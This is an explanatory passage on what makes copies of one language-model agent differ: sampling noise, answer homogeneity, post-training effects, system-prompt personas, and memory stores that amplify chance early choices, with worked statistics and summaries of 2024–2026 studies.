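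Each car's desired speed rose and fell with the waves, with a standard deviation of about 2 m/s, but the cars' averages over the full 300-second run had a standard deviation of only 0.04 m/s. Using the squares of these figures as V_W and V_B gives a repeatability of about 0.0004.

### Did sampling cause the waves?

Qi and Guan attribute the waves to random sampling. They say the model gives slightly different answers to cars in the same position, these differences shrink the gaps between cars, and hard braking then sends a wave backwards around the ring. Yet when they varied the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, the standard deviation of speed varied by only about 11%, between 1.97 and 2.18 m/s, and they conclude that the waves are not an artefact of sampling. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because temperature controls how random the sampling is. If two tokens' logits differ by 1, the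 odds of sampling the likelier token over the other are about 3 to 1 at T = 0.9 and about 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.1.

Saturation would reconcile them. If the road amplifies small differences until the cars are as bunched as they can get, the size of the waves depends on the road and the braking rules, and hardly at all on the size of the original difference. One test gives some support for this. Starting one car 1.33 m/s slower than the others made the early part of a run more uneven but changed the standard deviation in the last 90 seconds by less than 1%. Sampling noise also persists at T = 0.1, where two tokens whose logits differ by 0.1 still have odds of 2.7 to 1.

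But the first differences may not have come from sampling. Qi and Guan give two accounts of the start of a run. In one, 22 cars with identical inputs receive nine different desired speeds within the first half second. In the other, all 22 calls at time zero return the same decision to hold steady, and five cars get a different decision half a second later. By then the cars' speeds already varied, with a standard deviation of 0.047 m/s, or about 0.17 km/h. The prompt gives speeds to a tenth of a km/h, which is precise enough to show differences of that size.

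The simulator probably caused that difference in speed. It adds a small random amount to each car's acceleration, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². If it draws a new amount every tenth of a second, the speeds after five draws will have a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.1 × √5, or 0.045 m/s, close to the observed 0.047 m/s. The five cars may have received different answers because they sent the model different numbers.

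A similar doubt applies to the paper's most striking example, in which three cars faced gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres at the same moment. The model output a speed decrease of 0.1 m/s for two of them and an increase of 0.5 m/s for the third. The three situations were similar but not identical, so the difference could come from random sampling or from the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Sending one fixed situation to the model many times at each temperature would distinguish between these explanations.

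Either way, small differences between copies could determine what happened to the whole group. When the model drove 5 of the 22 cars and the formula drove the rest, traffic kept flowing in 5 of 11 runs and jammed in the other 6, with no intermediate outcomes. The same model had much less effect on an emptier road, where traffic kept flowing at 8.22 m/s with the model driving all 10 cars.

These results come from one preprint that tested one fairly small model with one prompt and three runs at each temperature. A larger model might react less sharply to a few centimetres of gap. The finding that no car kept its tendency is safer to generalise, because nothing in the prompt told the model which car it was driving.

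### Repeated answers are often alike

In writing tasks, researchers have mostly worried about too little variation. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, at T = 1 and top-p 0.9. The requests were based on real chatbot conversations. They then measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

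More randomness increased variety only a little. With min-p sampling at T = 2, 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Different models also gave similar answers to the same request, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. An operator who replaces some copies with another company's model may therefore get less variety than expected.

A similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests, because much of the score reflects a shared topic and format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two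 to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain the whole effect.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river. Among answers that committed to a single metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so two drawn at random from that group would both use a river about 72% of the time. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and the river is also a very old human metaphor. Nobody yet knows how much more alike the models are than people would be. A small pilot with paid human writers failed because the researchers suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

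Similar answers can still lead to different results. Two refund letters may have nearly the same embedding even though one grants the refund and the other refuses it. The similarity scores therefore don't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that the outcome of office tasks often changed from run to run.

### Where the variety went

Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is a likely cause of the sameness. Much of it rewards answers that human raters prefer. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour text that the model already found likely, even when choosing between equally correct answers, a tendency called typicality bias. This bias would reduce variety even if the training reproduced the raters' preferences perfectly, and collecting more ratings would not remove it.

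The effect resembles a lower temperature. In a standard version of this training, the best attainable model gives each answer a probability proportional to

p × exp(r/β)

where p is the answer's probability before training, r is its reward and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose the reward contains a bonus for familiarity equal to α log p, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The new probabilities are then proportional to p^(1 + α/β). If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up with 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Setting the temperature to 0.5 would have changed three tokens with those probabilities in just the same way.

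Post-training doesn't always have this result. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, a model's outputs can be more varied than the data they should match, and that training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety.

An operator can't undo post-training, but can ask for variety in the prompt. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the operator asks the model to write several answers in one reply and state a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, after which the software draws one from the list. Each joke is in the context when the model writes the next, so the model can avoid repeating itself, which separate runs can't do. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, and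 they may not match the ones it computes for its tokens.

Newer tests suggest that most of the gain in diversity comes from asking for a list of answers, rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request to generate all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 77.62% with verbalized sampling and 92.80% with the plain request. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the figures were 89.30% and 92.44%. Both models are now old, and a version of verbalized sampling that moved the request for probabilities into the user's message did slightly better than the plain request on the Llama model.

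Rewording the request has mixed effects too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five phrasings, such as asking for an original metaphor without clichés, and all five made the embeddings more varied. The effective number of ideas went from 3.34 to at most about 4, which was not a statistically significant change. The most common idea became less dominant, but many more answers became impossible to classify.

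These methods increase V_W but leave V_B at zero because every copy receives the same request. To create lasting differences, the operator would have to save the listed answers and give each agent a different one.

### When noise is useful

Noise helps when somebody can tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a copy solves a task with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

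1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt (p = 0.05), it has a 64% chance of getting at least one of 20 independent attempts right (k = 20). Solving the task this way requires a reliable checker to pick out the correct attempt, such as a set of tests for a computer program. If every run gave the same answer, nineteen of the attempts would be redundant.

The formula applies to a single task, and using an average p for many tasks overstates the share solved at least once. Suppose p is 0.10 on half of the tasks and zero on the rest, so the average is still 0.05. In twenty attempts, the model would then solve 88% of the first half at least once and none of the second, or 44% overall instead of 64%. Real tasks can be just as uneven. Qwen3.8-27B solved about a tenth of Li and colleagues' office tasks on all twenty attempts. If the tasks had all been equally hard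 for it, the share it solved at least once would imply a p of about 0.11, and twenty successes in a row would be practically impossible.

Raising the temperature makes the attempts less alike, so the model may succeed on tasks where its most likely answer is wrong. But it also puts more unlikely tokens into every attempt, which can lower p on tasks that the model usually gets right.

The checker's mistakes matter most when p is small. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. With p = 0.05, each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct and accepted, and a 4.75% chance of being wrong and accepted. The first answer that passes is correct only about 51% of the time, and further attempts don't improve that figure. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the figure rises to 84%.

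A shop that can check refund letters against its rules could use this method on every difficult case. It would have to pay for up to twenty attempts each time, because the copy that wrote the good letter has the same 5% chance as the others of writing a good one for the next case.

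## How much do prompts and personas make copies differ?

Unlike sampling noise, a system prompt stays with an agent from one task to the next, so two agents with the same weights but different prompts can differ in their long-run averages. Estimates of the share of variance that prompts explain range from almost none to almost all, depending on the prompts compared and the tasks.

### How a prompt acts on an answer

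The system prompt is always in the context, so changing it can shift the token probabilities at every step of every answer. Small shifts compound over a long answer. If a persona makes each of 50 tokens 5% more probable, the whole passage becomes 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11, times as probable. A persona can also greatly change the probability of a single word, as the one the shop's owner gave B did for "refund".

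A prompt is also the easiest lasting difference to copy exactly, since it is usually a few hundred words of text and copying it takes no training. If the weights, tools and sampling settings are the same, the copy starts with exactly the same output probabilities as its parent. An adapter contains millions of numbers and works only with its own base model, while a memory store can grow very large and needs the same search software to have the same effect. Prompts are just as easy to vary, since a person or a model can reword one in seconds, as Claude did for the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

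### Personas with more or fewer symptoms

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found very large persona effects. The researchers tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, using personas with low, moderate and high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms and a default condition with no persona. They worded each persona in three ways.

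In each of 3,473 separate conversations, a model described its typical workday and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then scored each description on the observer's version, without seeing the persona. As a check, five psychologists scored 20 of the descriptions, and their average scores agreed closely with the models' scores.

The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% of the variance in observer ratings. The choice of model accounted for 0.3% and 2.6%, respectively, and the wording of the persona for less than 1% of each. These three factors left about 7% of the variance in each measure unaccounted for.

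Sampling noise probably accounts for only part of that 7%. The analysis estimated one effect each for persona, model and wording, so the remainder also includes any effects of particular combinations. The effect of wording, for example, depended on the persona. The moderate persona averaged 21.1 on the self-report when the prompt described the symptoms in sentences and 15.1 when it rated them on a seven-point scale. With the high persona, the rating scale gave the higher score, 30.1 compared with 28.2. These opposite shifts partly cancel in an average over personas, so wording looks less important than it was for the moderate persona. An operator who rewords prompts to create new variants could get a six-point difference without intending to change the character.

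The models also differed in how much their scores varied. For the moderate persona, the standard deviation of self-reports was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.25 for GPT OSS.

### Fading in long conversations

In 1,370 further conversations, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the models talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner, which asked simple questions and gave no opinions. The high persona's observer score fell from 17.5 after six turns to 15.3 after twelve and 14.0 after eighteen. The moderate persona's fell from 13.2 to 10.8. Self-reported scores hardly changed, with the high persona's average rising from 28.2 to 28.4.

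The observers scored all the turns up to that point, so the persona may have faded more in the late turns than these figures suggest. If a score is the average over the turns, the high persona must have scored about 11.4 in the last six (3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3). But some of the decline may come from the conversation or the raters. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the topic may have drifted to matters where symptoms show less, that a bland partner gives a speaker little to react to, and that the rating models may judge longer texts differently. The high persona's score fell by 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and by 1.6 with Claude.

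Fading reduces the differences between agents and makes each agent less predictable. For the high and low personas alone, the published averages and standard deviations imply that persona explained about 96% of the variance in observer ratings after six turns and 86% after eighteen. The later figure is still large, but these two personas are at opposite ends of the scale.

The prompt stays in the context word for word as the conversation grows, which may be why the questionnaire answers remain stable. A copy that receives only the prompt starts without the added conversation, so it should express the persona at full strength. A copy that receives the whole conversation would express it only as strongly as its parent did at the end.

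### The same game with three stories

Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, studied what agents do rather than what they write about themselves. They built three text games with the same structure but different stories: a student traces a disease outbreak on an island, a support engineer looks for a computer fault, and a detective investigates a diamond theft. Each game has four stages, six locations and four kinds of action (reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around). The agent can use each source of information only once per stage, so it has to choose.

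Wang and colleagues wrote ten personas based on learning styles, such as a methodical reader, a quick and intuitive learner, and a sociable learner who prefers conversation. Each description was about 80 words long and stayed the same in every game. With three models, seven scenarios per game and three attempts at each scenario, they collected 1,890 sessions.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Talking made up 29% of GPT-4o's actions in the disease game, 18% in the detective game and 6% in the computer game, where reading made up 58%. The other two models followed the same pattern.

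These habits did not always help. Agents that read more in the computer game succeeded more often, but GPT-4o agents that talked more in the disease game did worse. The habits also did not depend on the names of the actions. When Wang and colleagues replaced the verbs with codes in 21 sessions, the share of talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%.

They also trained a classifier to identify the persona from 16 measures of behaviour. When trained on one game and tested on another, it was right 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The personas may still have affected behaviour in the new game. A classifier trained on the computer game labelled 96.7% of the disease sessions as the sociable persona, presumably because agents with every persona talked more there.

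A fairer test compares each agent with the others in the same game. Wang and colleagues measured how far each persona departed from the game's average on each measure, then correlated these departures between games. A score of 1 means that a persona departs from the average in the same way in every game. The sociable persona averaged 0.44 across the three models, while one that focused on the big picture averaged −0.13. Scores also depended on the model. A confident, decisive persona scored 0.73 with Llama-3.1-70B and −0.15 with GPT-OSS-120B, so a prompt that reliably changes one model's behaviour may not reliably change another's.

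### Why the two sets of results differ

In the ADHD experiments every agent had the same task, while in the games the task's story changed. The story is part of the situation, so its effect counts toward neither V_B nor V_W as long as all the agents do the same job. Within a single game, persona explained up to 64% of the variance in an action, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. Selection among agents that all repair computers could act on those differences.

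The story can also have a large effect even when a persona has the same effect in every game. Suppose one persona makes an agent talk 6 percentage points more than another in all three games. Each persona is then 3 points from their average, so the variance between them is 3², or 9, in squared percentage points. GPT-4o's averages of 29%, 18% and 6% have a variance of 88 across the stories. The story would therefore explain about ten times as much variance as the persona.

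The measures also differed. A model filling in an ADHD questionnaire has a description of its symptoms in the context and can mostly copy the answers from it, whereas a model choosing an action in a game has to work out whether someone who "focuses on overall concepts" would read a report or question a witness.

The range of personas matters just as much. For two personas tested equally often, with averages d points apart, persona's share of the variance is

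(d²/4) / (d²/4 + V_W).

Doubling the distance between two personas' averages quadruples the variance between them. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' self-report data, agents without a persona averaged 14.7 (standard deviation 4.45), and agents with the moderate persona averaged 18.5 (standard deviation 3.99). The variance between the two groups, d²/4, is 3.6 and the variance within them, V_W, is 17.9, so persona explains 17% of the total variance. For the low, moderate and high personas together, which averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, the same kind of calculation gives 94%.

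| Personas compared | Persona's share of variance, self-reports | Persona's share of variance, observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Low, moderate and high | 94% | 89% |
| Moderate and high | 71% | 31% |
| None and low | 80% | 20% |
| None and moderate | 17% | 84% |

In these figures, each persona has equal weight, and V_W includes differences between models and wordings. The last two rows also show that which persona has an effect can depend on the measure. Without a persona, the models reported moderate symptoms on the questionnaire but included almost none in their stories about workdays. So a low-symptom persona changed their questionnaire answers a lot and their stories very little, while a moderate persona did the opposite.

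The 92% share depends on the personas covering most of the scale. An operator whose prompts are all versions of a helpful shop assistant should expect a much smaller share, even with the same model.

### Words that name an action

A persona seems more likely to affect what an agent does if its text names something the agent can do. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewriting the sociable persona for GPT-4o. In the original, the agent prefers learning through "conversation and discussion". In the new version, it values "dialogic sense-making", which keeps the same general attitude without naming an action. The persona's score on the index of consistency between games fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

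That percentage makes the change look larger than it was, because 0.22 was already low. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the shuffles scored above 0.33. The amount of talking shows the effect better. Both the original and rewritten personas talked more than the average agent in all three games, but the rewritten one's lead was 61% smaller in the disease and computer games and 79% smaller in the detective game. The rewrite was also full of jargon, so the loss may come partly from vagueness and partly from an unusual style.

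A second rewrite, of a persona that wants to examine every source once, lowered the index by 57%, from 0.86 to 0.37. This drop is hard to interpret because the same persona had scored about zero with GPT-4o in the main runs.

The number of action words in a persona does not by itself predict whether the persona carries over. The quick, intuitive persona contained none of the words on Wang and colleagues' list but ranked second for consistency, because skimming and moving on is a distinctive way to play. The persona that examines everything contained four of them but ranked ninth, because its words pointed to every kind of action at once.

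Direct orders worked better than descriptions. When the prompt required at least 60% of actions to be of one kind, agents took that kind of action more often in eight of nine combinations of order and game. The exception was the order to run tests in the detective game, which had no effect; agents there already ran many. The story still mattered, as the share of the required action differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games.

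This suggests that an operator who has a model rewrite prompts could accidentally lose a useful trait. A rewrite can keep the meaning of "talk to the customer before you check the records" but replace the words that made the agent do it.

### When other agents decide who does well

In some populations, an agent's success depends on how other agents respond to it. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated a social network in which 20 to 40 agents wrote posts and commented on one another's. Five open models ran the agents. Each persona came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and consisted of a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the models among the personas to separate the effects of the two.

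In networks with two models, persona explained 8.6% of the variance in comments per post and the model explained 10.2%. In networks with four models, persona explained 5.6% and the model explained 31.7%. Persona's share in the four-model networks may be smaller than 5.6%, because predictions based on persona did worse on new data than guessing the average.

The personas clearly changed the agents' wording. Given a single post or comment, a classifier identified which of 43 personas wrote it 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. The same method identified which of five models wrote it 92% of the time. The differences in wording between personas had little to do with how many comments a post attracted.

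Here too, the shares depend on the range of models Roytburg and Ippolito compared. Without the runs that included GLM-4, the choice of model explained only 2.3% of the variance in two-model networks, and persona explained 13.3%. Without the runs that included Magistral-Small, a model whose posts drew few comments, the figures were 25.2% and 9.2%. Copies of one model have no such differences, which leaves only persona, memory and chance. The experiments don't show how large persona's share would be among such copies, because they included no single-model networks and did not separate sampling noise from other unexplained variance.

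### Persona and temperature compared

An operator who wants more variety can give the copies different personas or raise the temperature. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, compared the two on 100 open-ended questions from real users, with seven models. The baseline was 20 runs without a persona. For the persona conditions, Yao described the same 20 people at four levels of detail, from one sentence about their occupation to a biography of about 150 words. A language model then extracted the individual opinions from each answer, so that small talk and differences in format would not count as variety. Yao measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings.

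The single-sentence persona (for example, "You are an elementary school teacher") produced most of the gain in variety on most models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location gave no consistent improvement and reduced variety on three of the seven models. Yao suggests that an occupation evokes a wide range of ideas, while a list of attributes may push the model towards a stereotype. The full biographies increased the average distance by 13.6% over the baseline.

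This figure allows a rough estimate of V_B. The runs without a persona used identical agents, so all of their variation was within-agent variance. If personas left within-agent variance unchanged, the extra 13.6% is V_B, and about 12% of the variation in opinions was between agents (0.136/1.136). That assumption may be wrong, since agents with biographies gave about 40% fewer opinions per question, and each agent's opinions may also have become less varied. Even so, 12% is far below the roughly 90% for the ADHD personas.

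Using more personas added new kinds of opinion but hardly increased the average distance. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups of five, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from the others. About 30% would be missing by chance, judging by random halves of the runs without a persona.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect, as did an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. But this is a small change in temperature. If two tokens' logits differ by 1, it lowers the odds in favour of the more likely token from 4.2:1 to 2.7:1. A comparison of the effects of persona and temperature depends on the range tested for each.

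When temperature was varied over a wider range, it had a more consistent effect than persona. Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, had pairs of agents label 579 passages from maths tutoring sessions, discuss any disagreement and, if necessary, leave the decision to a third agent. They used six open models, temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and personas that were bold, empathetic or neutral. For all six models, higher temperature made the two agents less likely to agree immediately. Giving the agents different personas had the same effect for four of the models.

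Sampling noise could also hide the effect of personas. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, giving agents different personas multiplied the odds of immediate agreement by 0.54 at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the fitted statistical model implies a factor of 1.06, which is practically no effect. If agents with different personas already disagree by chance most of the time, their personas can't add much disagreement.

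This disagreement did not reliably improve the final labels. The mix of personas had no significant effect on agreement with the human labels in any model, and higher temperature slightly reduced agreement in two models. Borchers and colleagues also compared the group's labels with those of a single agent in 432 combinations of model, label, persona and temperature. The difference was statistically reliable in 70 combinations, and the single agent did better in 65 of them. The other five all involved one model and one kind of label.

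Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that giving agents varied personas does not prove that they will behave differently. They reviewed 21 simulations of social life and found that fewer than half measured how much the agents' behaviour varied. Most of the simulations that measured it found that agents varied less than people do. In a game where players choose a number, for instance, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people but chose the less popular ones much less often than people did.

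Combining personas with temperature changes can also make answers vary more than either does alone. Fu and colleagues had each model invent a persona at random and answer in that role. Without a persona and at ordinary temperature, the average similarity between a model's answers to one question was above 0.8. An invented persona or an extreme temperature alone left it above 0.7, while the two together lowered it to about 0.65. At the highest temperature, a language model rated the answers' coherence at about 7 out of 10. The invented personas differed from one another more than the answers did, so some of the variety in the descriptions was lost when the models answered.

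Each run generates a new persona, so the extra variety appears between runs of the same copy. To make the copies differ consistently from one another, the operator has to save the persona descriptions and put a different one in each copy's system prompt.

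## How does memory turn identical agents into different ones?

Copies have different prompts only if someone writes them, but memory can make copies differ without any such decision. Identical agents with empty memory stores start with a between-agent variance, V_B, of zero, but V_B can grow as they store different notes.

### The memory loop

Suppose copies A and B of the shop's assistant are identical again and have empty memory stores. Each gets a letter about a grinder that broke after 34 days. A happens to draw "refund" and B "replacement", and both customers are happy. The software then prompts each copy to note what worked. When the next late claim arrives, A's search finds its note about a refund and B's finds its note about a replacement. A is now more likely than B to give a refund. If it does, it will save another note in favour of refunds.

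The formula of Luo and colleagues covers half of this loop, in which the agent searches its store and acts on what it finds. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, add a formula for the other half, in which the store grows. In simplified form, it is:

M_{k+1} = M_k ∪ {(τ_k, e_k, y_k)}

Here M_k is the memory store when the agent starts its k-th task, τ_k. After the task, the agent adds τ_k, its actions e_k and the outcome y_k to the store. Because the actions are sampled randomly, what the agent stores varies by chance, and this variation can influence any later task.

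Copies can come to differ through sampling or through what they experience. The agent generates its own notes, so two copies can write different notes about the same event. They may also meet different customers, or the same customers in a different order. For one memory agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 points from sampling. Task order therefore accounted for about 73% of the combined variance from these two sources (3.24/4.45).

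### An urn that preserves chance events

A Pólya urn illustrates how a loop like this can preserve chance events, though it does not model how a language model works. Suppose an agent repeatedly has to choose between a refund and a replacement, with no reason to prefer either. Its store is an urn that starts with one note for each option. Each time, the agent draws a note at random, follows the option written on it, puts the note back and adds another of the same kind.

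An agent without memory would give a refund with probability 1/2 each time. After 100 choices, the share of refunds varies across such agents with a standard deviation of √(0.25/100), or 0.05, so nearly all of them have given between 40 and 60 refunds. Among agents with urns, every number of refunds from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

Three choices are enough to see why. The sequence refund, refund, replacement has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The sequence replacement, refund, refund has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The order makes no difference, and any particular sequence with k refunds in n choices has the probability

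k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) whatever k is, or 1/101 for 100 choices.

The memoryless agents' shares become more alike as the agents make more choices, and after 10,000 choices the standard deviation is only 0.005. Each urn agent instead settles on its own share, and these shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.29. The variance of a single choice across all agents is 0.25 in both populations. For the memoryless agents, all of it is within-agent variance, V_W. For the urn agents, once their shares have settled, the between-agent variance, V_B, is 1/12 and V_W is 1/6, so repeatability is one third, compared with zero for the memoryless agents.

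Early choices matter most. The first draw changes the chance of another refund from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point. Starting all agents with the same notes therefore keeps them more alike. If every urn began with ten notes of each kind, the long-run shares would have a standard deviation of only 0.11.

In the urn, each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, but an agent's notes need not have that effect. If customers complain about replacements and the agents write this down, all of them will move towards refunds and memory will make them more alike. This correction works only for agents that keep trying both options. An agent whose first refund happened to go badly may stop offering refunds and never find out that the result was bad luck.

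### How closely agents follow their notes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents tend to repeat what they retrieve. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. They tested three agents: one answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

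Xiong and colleagues also ran each agent several times from the same starting memory, changing only the rule for adding to it. With a memory that never changed, the driving agent succeeded on 40.53% of about 2,000 tasks. It succeeded on 32.48% when it stored every attempt, and on 50.94% when it stored only attempts that passed a comparison with the right answer. The difference in storage rules left initially identical agents 18 points apart. This gap doesn't show how far chance would separate agents that follow the same rule.

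*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports how scores varied with the random seed on tasks where a fact had changed since the agent first recorded it. Agents that searched their notes by embedding scored from 0.45 to 0.90. The search could return both the old fact and the new one, and the agent had to work out which to use. Agents whose memory condensed notes into summaries scored from 0.80 to 1.00 on the same tests, so the design of the memory affects how much copies can differ by chance.

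Memory can also make a single agent more predictable. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built memory stores from real users' chatbot conversations. They asked six models open-ended questions, each related to one of the user's preferences but set in a different situation, and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 1. A language model grouped together answers that would be equally useful to the user. Averaged over five memory systems, entropy, which measures how evenly answers spread over the groups, was 34.1% lower than without memory. All ten answers fell into one group for about 34% of the questions, compared with about 6% without memory.

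Putting the user's whole history into the context had almost no effect on variety on average, so the loss of variety seems to come from how memory systems extract preferences and retrieve the relevant ones. Memory lowered V_W. It presumably also raises V_B, if different users' preferences lead their agents to different answers, but Tan and colleagues could not measure this because they paired each question with only one user's history.

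How long a chance event affects an agent depends on what the agent stores. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe how an error can remain after the note that introduced it is gone. Suppose A concludes from one lucky case that grinders never need a receipt, acts on this rule for a month, and saves records of what it did. If the owner then deletes the rule, A may infer it again from those records. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, though associations alone can't establish it.

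Their remedy is to keep the records but write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. On ALFWorld, an agent based on Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of new tasks with this method and on 33.3% when it stored both records and rules. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the agent that stored both scored 7.2%, lower than the 9.4% for one without any stored experience. The remedy showed no clear advantage with the stronger Gemma-4-31B on ScienceWorld, where it scored 54.1% and storing both scored 56.3%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

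Errors can disappear on their own from a store that the software keeps rewriting. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) compared such a store with one that saved each conversation as a separate entry. An error's influence faded steadily in the rewritten store but stayed high in the other, where searches could still find the faulty entry. The same should apply to harmless accidents, such as A's first refund.

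### Ten agents without a past

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) was an early test of whether agents that start out alike can become different. They placed ten agents at random on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. All ten ran on the same Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, and started with no persona or memories. Their initial prompts differed only in their names and coordinates. At each of 100 steps, an agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, rewrote a summary of its situation and chose a move. The summary was its only memory, and each new version replaced the old one.

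Takata and colleagues measured personality with the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a 93-item questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types, each with a four-letter code. At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ, and eight of them gave identical answers. After 100 steps, four agents were ISTJ, three were ENTJ, and one each was ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. No agent kept its original type, so the group had shifted as a whole as well as spread out.

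The types may exaggerate the change, because on three of the four scales the agents started close to the middle, where a few different answers can change a letter. The agents' messages give more concrete evidence of separate histories. The grid was empty, but Agent 6 often wrote about a hill and Agent 9 about a cave system. Agent 9 was within reach of other agents only at the first step, so its own summaries probably kept it writing about the cave.

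Takata and colleagues' controls were not adequate to show that memory caused the differences. They tested the effect of communication by running the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges, including zero, and found more personality types when agents could exchange messages. They reported no version without memory, and they did not erase the summaries before the final questionnaire to see whether the differences would disappear. The agents' prompts also still contained their names and positions, which could also have contributed to the differences. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) similarly criticizes this line of work for showing by observation that agents become different while leaving the mechanism implicit.

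### Exchanging memories between agents

Alisch and colleagues came closer to isolating memory by moving it from one agent to another. Their fifty agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and had no task. They could post in public, send private messages and join group chats.

Chance had a large effect on the agents' relationships. Across the ten worlds, which all started alike, 544 different pairs stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row, but 370 of them did so in only one world. Personas also mattered, since 23 pairs formed in four or more worlds, about twice as many as expected if each agent had kept its number of partners but paired up at random. With Llama 4 Scout as the model, no pair formed in four or more worlds.

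To swap memories, Alisch and colleagues added the agent with the authoritarian persona to a separate world and paired it with each of twenty ordinary agents. The ordinary agents kept their personas but received its memory, and the authoritarian persona received theirs. Each combination of persona and memory then completed a set of 40 tasks outside the running world at ten points in its history, which gave 105 measures of behaviour. The table shows the average distance from the centre of the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

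| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian memory moved it 59% of the way from 0.187 to 0.898, and giving it the authoritarian persona moved it 53%. Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.02), but the average difference was only 0.037.

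The two effects add up to more than 100%, which may mean that they overlap. The authoritarian agent wrote its own memories, so they contain its opinions and way of speaking as well as events. An ordinary agent that reads them receives part of the persona along with the experience, so the experiment can't show how much difference experience makes on its own. All twenty pairs also shared the same world, model and donor.

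A better test for identical agents would be to swap memories between two copies of the same agent from different worlds. The copies would have the same weights and persona and differ only in their histories. This comparison could use agents from the ten repeated worlds.

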